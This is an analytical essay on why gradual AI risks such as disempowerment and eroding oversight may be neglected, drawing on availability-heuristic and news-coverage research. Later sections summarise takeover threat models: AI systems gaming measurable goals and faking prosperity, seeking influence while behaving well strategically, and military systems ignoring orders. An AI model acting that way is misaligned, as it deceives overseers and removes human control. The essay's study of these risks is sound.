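# Why slow AI risks get less attention than dramatic ones

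## What the neglect claim says

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm through a sudden event or a gradual drift. In a sudden event, an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, might break into a company's servers overnight and copy the customer records. By the next afternoon the company has timestamped logs, a list of customers to warn and a suspect. A gradual drift might happen in a benefits office where software drafts each decision and a member of staff approves it. In the first year the staff read every file. Because the drafts are mostly right and the applications keep coming, each year the staff approve more decisions and check fewer, until hardly anyone opens a file, although a person still approves every decision as the office's rule requires.

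The neglect claim is the view that dangers like the one in the benefits office get less attention than they deserve because they leave behind nothing that people remember. Several larger worries about AI fit this description. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in running them. Erosion of oversight is the weakening of human checks on AI decisions while the formal procedure stays in place, as happened on a small scale in the benefits office. Epistemic degradation is a slow decline in how well people and institutions form true beliefs and share common facts. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the concern about slow risks back to Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), which describes how AI systems with the wrong goals could leave humanity "going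 out with a whimper".

### Slow and sudden risks

A sudden risk is one whose harm would arrive in an identifiable event, such as an AI takeover or an attack carried out with AI's help. A slow risk is one whose harm builds through many small changes, with no single event to mark it. Either kind can be mild or severe. A break-in carried out with AI's help might give a company a miserable month and lose it some customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat the slow risk they named gradual disempowerment as existential, meaning that it could end humanity or its hold on its own future.

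A slow change can also be under way already, even if it has no specific date. Experts interviewed for CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* warned that, despite the word "gradual", the problem does not belong to the far future.

The two kinds of risk are less distinct than their definitions suggest. One of the people who coined the term wrote about a year later, in *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, that a sudden seizure of power by AI and a gradual handover by people lie on a spectrum, with many cases in between where people give up control through recklessness or negligence. The author thinks both would likely happen together, with competition pushing everyone to hand over more and race ahead, people ignoring the warning signs, and a rogue system appearing at some point. A slow risk can therefore end in a sudden event,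 and in such cases it helps to ask how much people had already lost before the event.

An incident is a harmful event, such as the break-in, with a date, a place, a victim and a cause that someone can name. The benefits office has no incident to report, at least until somebody connects a particular wrong decision with the files that nobody read. An exemplar is a particular case, remembered or imagined, that stands in people's minds for a class of risk. Many incidents never become exemplars because people forget them. Exemplars can also come from fiction, and many people who picture an AI takeover are picturing a film.

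### The availability heuristic

The psychological part of the neglect claim goes back to *Availability*, in which Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this rule of thumb the availability heuristic. To estimate the divorce rate in a town, for instance, a person might think of divorces among acquaintances. The heuristic is sensible because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

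In one experiment, the psychologists asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but it is much easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. The typical estimate was that each letter came first twice as often as it came third. K actually comes third about twice as often as it comes first, so the typical estimate for K was off by a factor of about four. In another version, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

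A second experiment is closer to the question of dramatic and undramatic risks. People listened to a recording of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Those asked to recall the names remembered on average 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the rest. Others were asked whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of 99 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Because the list was almost evenly split, the result leaves open whether memorable examples could hide a large difference.

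Tversky and Kahneman gave two everyday examples of this effect. A driver who passes an overturned car by the side of the road feels for a while that an accident is more likely, though the road is as safe as it was the day before. People also find a nuclear war started by a malfunction more likely after watching a film about one, even though the film is fiction.

Nobody can count AI takeovers, or civilizations that gradually lost their influence, so the heuristic has to work differently here than it does with letters. At the end of their paper, Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when past cases seem irrelevant to a one-off event, people build scenarios, stories that lead from the present to the event. If a compelling story comes to mind, the event seems probable, and if none does, it seems unlikely or even impossible. They also thought that people consider only the simplest stories, in which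 most things stay as they are and few changes interact. If so, the story of the benefits office should come to mind less easily than a short story about a break-in with a culprit, because it involves rising caseloads, good software, tired staff and a budget, all shifting a little at a time.

This is also the part of the 1973 paper with the least evidence behind it. All ten experiments used questions with a countable right answer, and its remarks on unique events were presented as speculation. The paper did cite one outside observation, from a 1962 study by Robert Kates of people who manage land on flood plains. Kates found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses these managers thought worth worrying about, so they did not plan for a flood larger than any they had seen.

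The best-known figures comparing sudden harms with mostly gradual ones come from a 1978 study of causes of death by Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and others. According to *Availability*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease did, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. The comparison only roughly matches sudden and slow risk, since some diseases kill within days. The essay's explanation, that people hear more about some kinds of death than others, is a hypothesis that the figures support but do not prove.

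Tversky and Kahneman thought that people sometimes judge in other ways, such as by keeping a rough count or working from a general idea of how a process behaves, and that these judgements can be quite accurate. The neglect claim assumes that the heuristic governs judgements about AI, which is still an open question.

### Four steps from slow harm to neglect

Set out in full, the claim has four steps, and each can fail.

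1. Slow AI harms produce few incidents. No one in the benefits office can give the day on which checking stopped, and a wrongly refused application looks like an ordinary clerical error. The step fails if slow changes throw off incidents along the way: an applicant sues, say, and the court learns that nobody had opened her file.
2. Without incidents, people judge the risk low. Here the claim relies on the availability heuristic. The step fails if people reach their judgement by some other road, such as statistics, fiction, or watching AI change their own job.
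3. Attention and money follow that judgement. Journalists, research funders and governments would have to give more to a harm the likelier they think it is. They may respond instead to what a grant committee knows how to assess, or to what a minister can get done before an election.
4. The result is a mistake. Low attention is neglect only if slow risks deserve more of it. A person who expects a sudden catastrophe to come first, or who thinks that there is little anyone can usefully do yet about slow change, could accept the three earlier steps and still think that the money is going to the right place.

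Because the steps form a chain, moderate doubts about each add up to serious doubt about the whole. Someone who thinks each of the four steps is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the full chain at about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). That figure is not the probability that slow risks get too little attention, because they could be neglected for reasons unrelated to memory. People could also overlook slow risks for exactly the reason given and lose little by it. The sections that follow test the steps against evidence, beginning with the missing incident.

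### Who holds which part

Hardly anyone argues for all four steps. Most writers who complain of neglect say that slow AI risks lack attention and that this is bad, but they say little about the cause.

Jay Chooi, who founded and runs Robocurve, a company that tracks what AI-driven robots can do, told CBS News that a lot of people talk about rogue AI hacking into data centres, but that it is "not in the mainstream consciousness" that AI could take over merely by continuing to automate everything. He put this risk, known as gradual disempowerment, at the top of his list of worries and called it as serious as engineered pandemics or more destructive cyberattacks, so he clearly thinks the low attention is a mistake. He cited no survey. He described economic and political pressure as a reason organizations would replace people with machines, not as a reason the public fails to notice.

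Others make the claim about specialists and people who follow AI closely. Kulveit and colleagues contrast their scenario with the abrupt takeovers commonly discussed in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh holds that the usual discussion of AI catastrophe neglects gradual routes to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* that he had been trying to make the point for a while, with little success. These complaints could be true even if Chooi were wrong about everyone else, and the two audiences may differ. In *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, a co-author of the original paper reports that the idea tends to resonate more than rogue AI does with people outside AI safety circles, and that it led to articles in the Economist and the Guardian.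 This is an author's impression of how their own idea was received, but it runs against the neglect claim, and authors who misjudge how much attention their ideas get usually underestimate it.

Writers less often link the lack of incidents to weak responses. Sridharan, a corporate adviser, wrote in his Indian Express column *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* that governance often fails by waiting for "spectacular harm" instead of examining the conditions that make it possible. He also worried that "human in the loop", the usual phrase for keeping a person in charge of an automated decision, can become an empty reassurance, as in the benefits office example. His argument is close to the neglect claim, but it concerns how governments act, and he names no psychological cause.

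Few authors name availability as that cause, and none of those above does. The nearest thing to a test on AI itself is a study that compared several narratives about AI risk, reported in the Effective Altruism Forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*. The most compelling narrative had an identifiable victim, harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent. It was also the only invented story, set in the future, while the others came from news reports. So a vivid case can move people even when it never happened, as Tversky and Kahneman's remark about the nuclear war film would suggest. But a nerve agent is a sudden risk, and the study did not compare slow risks with sudden ones.

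A rival explanation to availability is that people avoid the argument. Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, described a year and a half of conversations with people who could follow other arguments about AI catastrophe but turned away from this one. Some passed the problem from one part of society to another, saying that the state would deal with lost jobs, democratic culture would keep the state honest, and so on in a circle. Others changed the subject to a more familiar AI risk or a detail of the economics. The preference for familiar risks may sound like availability, but these people had just heard the scenario described, so a lack of examples can hardly explain their response.

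Kulveit put more weight on incentives. The leading AI companies grew out of worries about power and technical danger, he wrote, and have no interest in dwelling on a problem that their plans do not address. Careers and grants in AI safety have formed around other questions, and he guessed that fewer than ten economists took this one seriously. He admitted that he did not know what was really going on. If people overlook slow risks because no example comes to mind, better examples should help. If the cause is incentives, examples may help less, because a researcher whose salary depends on a different problem may understand them and still keep working on that problem.

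## Why slow harms leave no incident, and what that does to judgement

Suppose a ferry sinks one evening in March and 100 passengers drown. By the next morning, newspapers have the date, the names of some of the dead and a photograph of the ship. Investigators suspect the cause was a door that the crew left open, and they publish a report within a year. When another ferry gets into trouble, journalists mention this one again. To become a remembered case, a harm generally needs a start date, identifiable victims, a cause that people can name, a report, and later events that bring it back to mind. The benefits office with its unread files has none of these.

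### How a slow harm fails to become a case

Checking at the benefits office declined gradually, so no particular day calls for a story about it. A reporter could write that staff now open a third of the files, down from half two years ago, but the story could just as well run next month, and something newer usually takes its place. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), from the data website Our World in Data, makes the same point about disease. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so tomorrow's headline would be the same as today's.

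The victims exist, but nobody can identify them. Suppose an office wrongly refused 2 per cent of valid applications when staff read every file, and wrongly refuses 3 per cent now that they do not. A third of today's wrong refusals come from the change, but no one can tell which third. Even the applicants cannot tell, because their refusal letters look much like those sent ten years ago.

Attribution, which means establishing that a factor caused a harm or a share of it, is harder still. The ferry investigators can ask how that evening differed from those when the ship crossed safely. In the office, hardly anything changes from one day to the next. Over ten years, though, the caseload, software, budget and staff have all changed, and people might still be reading the files if the caseload had been smaller or the software worse.

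Somebody also has to record the harm, and the people best placed to do so may prefer not to. The political scientist Allison Grossman argues in *No relief* (2024), a draft paper, that leaders who ask for foreign aid during a slow disaster such as a drought look incompetent to donors, because the request reveals an earlier failure by the state. The head of the benefits office is in a similar position, since a report on the unread files would reflect on the head's own management. If the head doesn't report them, the people who compile databases of AI incidents have nothing to enter.

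People recognise a harm as repeated only if they recognised an earlier case of it. When a second ferry sinks, they see another ferry disaster. Unread files may be piling up in a hundred offices at once, but nobody will see the second office as a repeat if nobody has identified the first as a case.

Slow changes sometimes produce incidents, but people can easily remember such an incident as something smaller than the change behind it. A lawsuit over a refusal that a clerk approved without opening the file would give people a date, a victim and a document, but they might still blame the wrong cause. One unread file looks like the fault of one careless clerk, so the office can apologise, discipline the clerk and carry on.

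People's idea of what is normal also shifts as conditions change. Suppose that the share of files the staff read falls by five percentage points a year for sixteen years, from every file to one in five, and that each member of staff stays for four years. The office loses 80 points, but no one who works there sees a loss of more than 20. A clerk who joins in the twelfth year learns that reading two files in five is how the job works, and may think a colleague who reads them all is slow. Asked whether checking is worse than usual, even a careful clerk can honestly answer that it is about the same. This is called a shifting baseline, a term from fisheries research, where scientists who began their careers with depleted stocks took those stocks as the natural level and measured later losses from there.

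### A hundred deaths among ten thousand

The difference between the ferry and a slow hazard has little to do with the number of people harmed. In a city of a million people, each with a 1 per cent chance of dying in any given year, we would expect 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 deaths a year. A pollutant that added 1 in 10,000 to everyone's yearly risk would add 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 expected deaths, the same toll as the ferry's.

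The yearly count also varies by chance. If the deaths are independent of one another, the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically falls from the expected figure, is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100. The pollutant therefore changes the expected count by no more than chance changes the actual count in an ordinary year. A clean city would record 10,100 deaths or more in about 16 per cent of years, and a polluted one would record fewer than 10,000 about as often. An official with one year's figures could not tell whether her city was polluted.

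More years of data make the extra deaths easier to detect, but slowly. Over *n* years the extra deaths add up to 100*n* while the standard deviation grows to 100√*n*, so the extra deaths equal √*n* standard deviations. It takes four years to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, and nine years to reach three. A country of 100 million people with the same pollutant would pass three standard deviations in the first year, with 10,000 extra deaths against a standard deviation of about 1,000.

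This assumes that the background risk stays at exactly 1 per cent, which it never does. If better heart treatment lowers it to 0.99 per cent, the treatment saves 100 lives a year in the city and hides the pollutant's effect on the totals, however many years or people the official counts. Flu and heatwaves raise the risk for many people at once, and make death counts swing by more than 100. To find the pollutant, she would need a comparison, such as a similar city without it, and a reason to make one. Her work would be much easier if the pollutant caused a disease that was otherwise rare. Doctors could tie mesothelioma to asbestos partly because the cancer is rare among people who never breathed the fibres. A wrongly refused benefit is more like a heart attack, which has many possible causes and was already common.

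A statistician who had only the city's yearly totals could not detect the ferry's 100 deaths either. People know about the sinking because the passengers died together on one evening, from one cause.

### What people think kills them

The next step of the neglect claim relies on the availability heuristic. The classic evidence comes from people's judgements about causes of death, which can be checked against the actual number of deaths. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) reports experiments in Oregon in which 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, were given 106 pairs drawn from a list of 41 causes of death. For each pair, they said which cause killed more Americans and how many times more.

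Stroke killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents together, but only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per cent of the League members chose it as the more common cause of death. The students' typical answer was that accidents killed 25 times as many people as stroke. More than half of the students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, but asthma killed about twenty times as many. The better-known finding, that people think accidents kill as many people as disease, comes from the students. The League members' typical answer was that disease killed 11.6 times as many people as accidents, not far from the true figure of 15.4. Well-informed people can get a comparison of this kind nearly right, at least when the categories are very broad.

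The same researchers went through 184 days of the local newspaper from 1975. It mentioned no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. It reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides and gave them 15 times the space, although suicide was more common. Among causes that were about equally common, people tended to give higher estimates for those with more deaths in the paper. Warning people about these biases did not help them correct their answers.

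Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes and underestimate deaths from "quiet killers". That is close to the contrast between sudden and slow risks, but people also overestimated deaths from cancer, which is usually slow, and underestimated deaths from lightning, which is sudden. Cancer has a name and a diagnosis, and people often know someone who is visibly ill with it. A slow harm can therefore be easy to remember once people can name it and see whom it affects.

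The psychologist Thorsten Pachur later found a more serious problem. The 1978 researchers had never run a statistical test of whether people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes differently. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) ran one on their data and on two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that had measured both people's judgements and media coverage for the same list. He classed 22 of the causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, and checked this by having 250 people rate how dramatic each one was. The media gave dramatic causes too much coverage in all three countries, but people overrated them only in the original American data. When he pooled the three studies, the evidence favoured drama making no difference to people's judgements by about seven to one.

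The number of cases people could recall among friends, relatives and acquaintances did predict their estimates of frequency. This is still a form of availability, but people seem to have used the examples they had reason to trust and discounted the ones from the news. The two later studies had only 45 and 85 participants, and Pachur co-authored both, so the result should be tested in a larger study by other researchers. Pachur also notes that the media may still shape how worried people are and which topics politicians take up, even if they do not shape estimates of frequency.

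This is a real setback for the neglect claim, because a step that many people treat as established rests largely on one data set from the 1970s. Slow harms could still be overlooked, however. People can count heart disease deaths among their acquaintances because a doctor named the cause of each one, but families don't identify a relative as a victim of unread files. If people judge by the cases in their own circle, a harm without a label could be missing from those cases as well as from the newspaper, though none of these studies tested a harm of that sort.

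### Which harms reach the news, and what follows

The evidence on news coverage is much firmer. Our World in Data compared deaths from fifteen causes in the United States in 2023 with coverage of those causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 per cent of the deaths and 7 per cent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism took up more than half of the coverage, though terrorism killed 16 people that year. The three outlets had very similar coverage despite their quite different politics.

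The most striking figure, that terrorism's share of *New York Times* coverage was over 18,000 times its share of deaths, should be read with caution. The methods note *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Acisu, 2025) explains that the count included articles on terrorism in conflicts, while the deaths were only American ones. The keywords were also broad and included "hostage". The overall pattern still holds. When Acisu repeated the searches on more than 200 American news sources, the shares were much the same, with somewhat more coverage of cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less of terrorism.

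News coverage of disasters shows a similar skew. Fetzer and Garg (2025) analysed 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that foreign coverage rises most after earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, and less after floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Speed cannot fully explain this, because many floods are sudden. The study also found that coverage rises strongly with the number of deaths.

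It is hard to tell whether news coverage changes what governments do, because a severe disaster attracts both coverage and aid. Eisensee and Strömberg's *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* addresses this by looking at disasters that compete with unrelated news. In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people on the day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American network news covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the storm's victims got no relief from the US government. A similar Indian storm a year earlier, on a quieter news day, had made the broadcasts, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid. The Olympic Games also crowd out other news, but they don't affect how badly a flood hurts people. So if disasters during the Games get less aid, the missing coverage is the likely reason.

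Among 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002, those that happened during the Olympics were about 5 percentage points less likely to reach the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raises the chance of relief by at most about 16 points on average. For borderline disasters, which make the news only when little else is happening, the estimate is around 70 points, with a wide margin of error. Coverage seems to matter most when officials could reasonably decide either to send relief or not.

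They also found that the television networks covered about 30 per cent of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, but fewer than 5 per cent of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. They estimated that, to have the same chance of coverage, a food shortage would have to kill 38,920 people for each person killed by a volcano.

That ratio probably exaggerates the effect of slowness. Eisensee and Strömberg counted a disaster as covered if a story ran between two days before its recorded date and forty days after. That window suits an earthquake, but a famine may have no clear first day, and the first story may come months later. They also had to drop 408 disasters whose records gave only a year. Researchers who study attention need dates, as journalists do, so their data may be thinnest on the slowest harms.

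Low coverage did not always mean little help, either. Droughts received American relief in 30 per cent of cases, against 19 per cent for disasters in general and 21 per cent for earthquakes, apparently because droughts killed far more people per event. But food shortages got relief in only 13 per cent of cases, and epidemics in 12 per cent.

What counts as slow also depends on the comparison. Eisensee and Strömberg discuss the economist Amartya Sen's argument that news coverage draws relief towards famines and away from everyday hunger, because famines are more dramatic. But a famine gets little coverage compared with a volcanic eruption. Slow AI risks may differ in the same way, and those that occasionally produce a dramatic event, as hunger produces famine, should get more attention than those that never do.

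Elected officials have a further reason to wait for an incident before acting. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) used American data on disasters, spending and elections, and found that voters reward the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. When preparation works, voters don't see the harm it prevented. A minister who pays for more staff to read benefit files would be in much the same position, because the cost would appear in this year's budget but nobody would see the refusals the staff had prevented.

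### Do vivid cases change minds?

An obvious remedy, telling people about a memorable case, may do little to change their beliefs. Psychologists call information vivid when it is concrete, emotional and easy to picture. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found little support for the idea that vivid information is more persuasive. There is some evidence that people remember it better, but experimenters have generally not found that it changes their opinions more.

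Later work on stories points the same way. Shen, Sheer and Li's *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of 0.063 between hearing a story and changes in attitudes, intentions or behaviour. That accounts for about 0.4 per cent of the variation in responses. The effect was significant for audio and video stories but not for printed ones. This is only indirect evidence about vividness, because stories can be dull and statistics can be vivid.

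Some researchers think the weak average effect of vividness hides real effects in opposite directions. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, argued that vividness can help, hurt or do nothing, depending on whether the information available to people favours the message, and their experiments supported this. For example, a vivid story about a robot takeover may hurt the message if it reminds someone of a film and the reasons it was silly. Others find the evidence that vividness matters more convincing. *Beyond the obvious*, a paper on how people process vivid information, cites several experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which such information carried more weight in judgements and decisions than it should have.

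Part of the disagreement may come from how the experiments are set up. Participants typically pay attention to the message they are given, vivid or plain, because that is their task. Newspaper readers choose what to read from stories an editor has already selected. Vividness can therefore have little effect on persuasion in experiments and still determine which risks people hear about. The news evidence for its effect on what people hear about is much stronger than the laboratory evidence for its effect on persuasion.

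### From deaths and disasters to AI

The studies of deaths and disasters covered harms that had already happened, such as deaths from strokes and tornadoes, and examined which ones people noticed. An AI takeover has not happened, so it has left no more incidents than gradual disempowerment has. The news evidence gives good reason to expect that journalists will cover an AI-assisted attack on a hospital more than ten years of unread files at a benefits office. It gives no direct reason to expect that people will find a takeover more believable than a slow loss of influence. Both are imagined futures, and if people do find a takeover more believable, novels and films may be the reason.

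Slow harms are also easier to count when they end in death. Heart disease may take forty years to develop, but each death from it has a date, and a doctor records the cause on a certificate. *Our World in Data* could compare news coverage with actual causes of death only because those certificates exist. Nobody keeps a similar record when a committee stops questioning its software, or when a town's voters find that their votes no longer affect much.

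On the other hand, most Americans will never experience a volcanic eruption, while many people now use AI at work. Pachur's results suggest that people give weight to what happens around them, and a clerk who approves AI drafts all day has seen oversight erode more closely than any reporter has. But she would still need to recognise it, and to her it may seem like an ordinary afternoon with too many files. If she joined the office recently, she has never seen it work any other way.

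## How people could lose influence without a takeover

When a clerk at the benefits office lets an AI system handle files she used to open herself, she gives up a little say over who gets a benefit. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper that gave this risk its name, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that if people gave up a little say in most companies, ministries and newsrooms over the same period, humanity could permanently lose control of its future, even if no AI system plotted against anyone.

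### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, cultures and states give people a good deal of what they want. They argue that something stops these systems from drifting too far from people's interests, though they don't claim the systems are fair. People exert some of this influence deliberately, when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. The rest comes from the systems' dependence on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so the people in charge have to keep much of the population healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

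People can depend on each other without needing to care about each other. For example, farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee to earn a living, and the customer can pay for it because somebody pays her to work too.

Kulveit and colleagues suspect that governments' dependence on their citizens keeps them responsive even more than elections do, and that people overlook this because they have never lived without it. The nearest real example is a rentier state, whose government gets most of its revenue from oil or similar sources. Such a government can use that money to pay off the army and the elite, and because it needs little tax from its citizens, it has less reason to listen to everyone else. The comparison has limits, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

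AI could remove the need for people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks. A calculator does the sums, but someone still has to know which sums to do. An AI system might eventually do both, which would leave displaced workers with fewer new jobs to move into. The whole argument depends on this step, because companies and governments will go on needing people if enough tasks remain that people do better or that customers want a person to do. Kulveit and colleagues cite economists who think AI could outperform workers at nearly all mental work, but nobody can yet show that it will.

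Even people who dislike the change would have reasons to go along with it. A company that has staff check every decision is slower than a rival that doesn't. Copying a trained AI system takes only computing power, while a new employee may need years of training. Employers also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but face few comparable rules for AI. Expectations can also speed up the change. If students expect AI to do most translation, fewer will train as translators, and in ten years an agency that wants a human translator may struggle to find one.

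Strikes, boycotts and votes would give people less control as institutions came to depend on them less. A strike has little force if the company can run without the strikers, and a boycott has less when the boycotters buy a smaller share of what the company sells. People would still have the vote, but a minister who relies on AI systems to draft, interpret and carry out a law has less control over the result, so she can do less for the people who elected her.

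### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may be richer than they are now, but they make a shrinking share of the decisions that matter. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even though the economy is enormously productive. Relative disempowerment could turn into absolute disempowerment if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing would then become more expensive, while films, games and conversation might cost almost nothing.

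Some researchers think losing influence would be a great loss even if people stayed wealthy, because they would no longer choose what the wealth was for. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might see a prosperous life with little influence as a fair bargain. But they would still have reason to worry about how long it would last, since people without influence could do little if the terms got worse.

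### A growing economy

If a country's output per hour of work rises by 2 per cent a year and hourly pay, after inflation, rises by 1 per cent, workers receive a shrinking share of the country's income as pay and benefits. This share, called labour's share, equals hourly pay divided by the value of hourly output, so it falls by about 1 per cent a year. If it starts at 53 per cent, it is about 52.5 per cent after one year, 48 per cent after ten and 43.5 per cent after twenty, even though hourly pay has risen by 22 per cent by then.

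In the seventh year, a newspaper could truthfully report record output, higher wages and a fall of half a percentage point in workers' share of income. Most readers would take this as good news, and might not notice the last figure. No worker would have taken a pay cut, and nobody could identify who had lost out because nobody could say whose raise should have been larger.

The money that doesn't go to workers mostly goes to the owners of companies, machines and land. Some of those owners are workers with pensions, and a government could tax the rest and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well this way for a long time. They worry that people's income would then depend on what they owned or what the state paid them, and no longer on anyone needing their work. Owning a lot at the start of a rapid change may not protect people for long, either. Kulveit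 and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Wages could even rise quickly before they fell. In the paper's simplified model, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to zero. Wages climb at first, then collapse before automation is complete. While many tasks still need a person, cheap machine work makes each hour of human work more valuable. Once few such tasks are left, too many workers compete for them. This is one possible path, not a forecast. If the economy did follow it, anyone who looked at wages while they were rising would conclude that the concerns had been mistaken.

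### A lively culture and an efficient state

Kulveit and colleagues apply an idea from evolutionary theory to culture. Songs, recipes, customs and beliefs spread when people repeat them, and those that badly damage a community tend to disappear when the community fails. This protection is weak, as the many harmful ideologies in history show, but it sets some limit. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read much of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread even if few people repeated it.

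A small version of this has already happened. In early 2023, some users of Microsoft's Bing Chat met a moody, sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. They posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the data that developers use to train new models. Users can now get unrelated models to behave like Sydney with a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but Sydney seems to have survived partly because AI systems can easily imitate it.

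Someone looking at culture in a given year would see more music, films and stories than ever, many of them made for one person. A lonely neighbour might have an AI companion and seem happier, and a child whose parents can't afford a tutor might have a patient one for free. These are real benefits, but people would have less influence over the culture as a whole, and no single song or conversation would reveal that. Kulveit and colleagues compare this loss to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures have little influence on the countries around them.

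The state might look better than it does today. Crime is down, officials take fewer bribes, tax refunds arrive sooner, the benefits office answers in an hour instead of a month, and elections go ahead as usual. But the government needs its people less. A ruler who orders police to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may refuse. A government with automated surveillance and security forces has less reason to worry about refusal, and it may be able to stop a protest before it starts. Citizens still have the right to protest on paper, but in a quiet year hardly anyone tries to use it, so nobody finds out whether protest would still work.

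In the absolute version of this loss of influence, AI systems write laws too complicated for anyone to follow without help, and officials come to treat human judgement as a source of delay or a security risk. By then the harm would be obvious, but citizens would have few ways left to act on it.

### Would people notice?

One reason for hope is that the economy, culture and state can keep each other in check. For instance, a government can tax AI companies, and voters can punish a government that doesn't. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also influence governments and voters. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking, and companies that gain from replacing people could do the same.

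Some remedies for one loss of influence would also cause another. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The payments prevent poverty, but citizens depend on a government that no longer depends on them, as in a rentier state. If the government instead restricts harmful AI-made culture, it gains more power over what people see and hear.

"Gradual Disempowerment" asks whether people would notice the change and coordinate to stop it. It answers "not necessarily", because companies would use their growing wealth to win over politicians and the public, and so grow wealthier still. This better explains why people might fail to stop the change than why they might fail to notice it. A trade unionist could understand what was happening and still be unable to stop it, and a country that held back could fall behind its rivals.

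There is less support for the claim that people won't notice. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that growth could hide the shift in economic power, and that people may not easily recognise the harms in advance. Both seem plausible, but the paper has no evidence about what people notice. This matters for the claim that slow risks are neglected, because if people see the change but cannot coordinate, memorable examples will not help much. Kulveit and colleagues think it is still possible to intervene, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Other writers expect societies to push back in time.

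### With and without a final event

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure, but many things people want are hard to measure. For example, police can easily count reported crimes but not all crimes. A police force that used AI to reduce complaints might do so at first by preventing crime and later by discouraging people from complaining. For a while, officials would notice the mismatch and choose a better measure, but they would lose the ability to do so as the systems grew more complicated. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and educated people would argue in good faith about whether there was a problem.

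Christiano describes what could happen if researchers don't learn to build AI that tries to do what its users intend, while Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every system did what its owner asked. Christiano's version is also harder to detect from statistics. If he is right, official figures would be among the first things to go wrong, because AI systems can learn to create the appearance of prosperity.

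In the more violent second half of Christiano's essay, some AI systems might come to seek influence for its own sake and behave well for as long as that helps them get it. Then, during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, many automated systems could fail together, leaving people unable to recover. Christiano doubts that societies would respond before they had a clear warning, and he notes that they may get no medium-sized warnings if they are good at stopping small failures. A lack of incidents may therefore be partly due to good engineering. He also imagines a quiet version, in which a general gives an order and finds that the army's systems ignore it.

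*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) defines two routes to existential catastrophe, both of which include a final event. On the decisive route, an extremely capable AI system causes an abrupt catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

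Her example of the accumulative route is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, criminals can break into household devices, and governments watch their citizens closely. Faked news has left people unsure what to believe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments are too busy with their own crises to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

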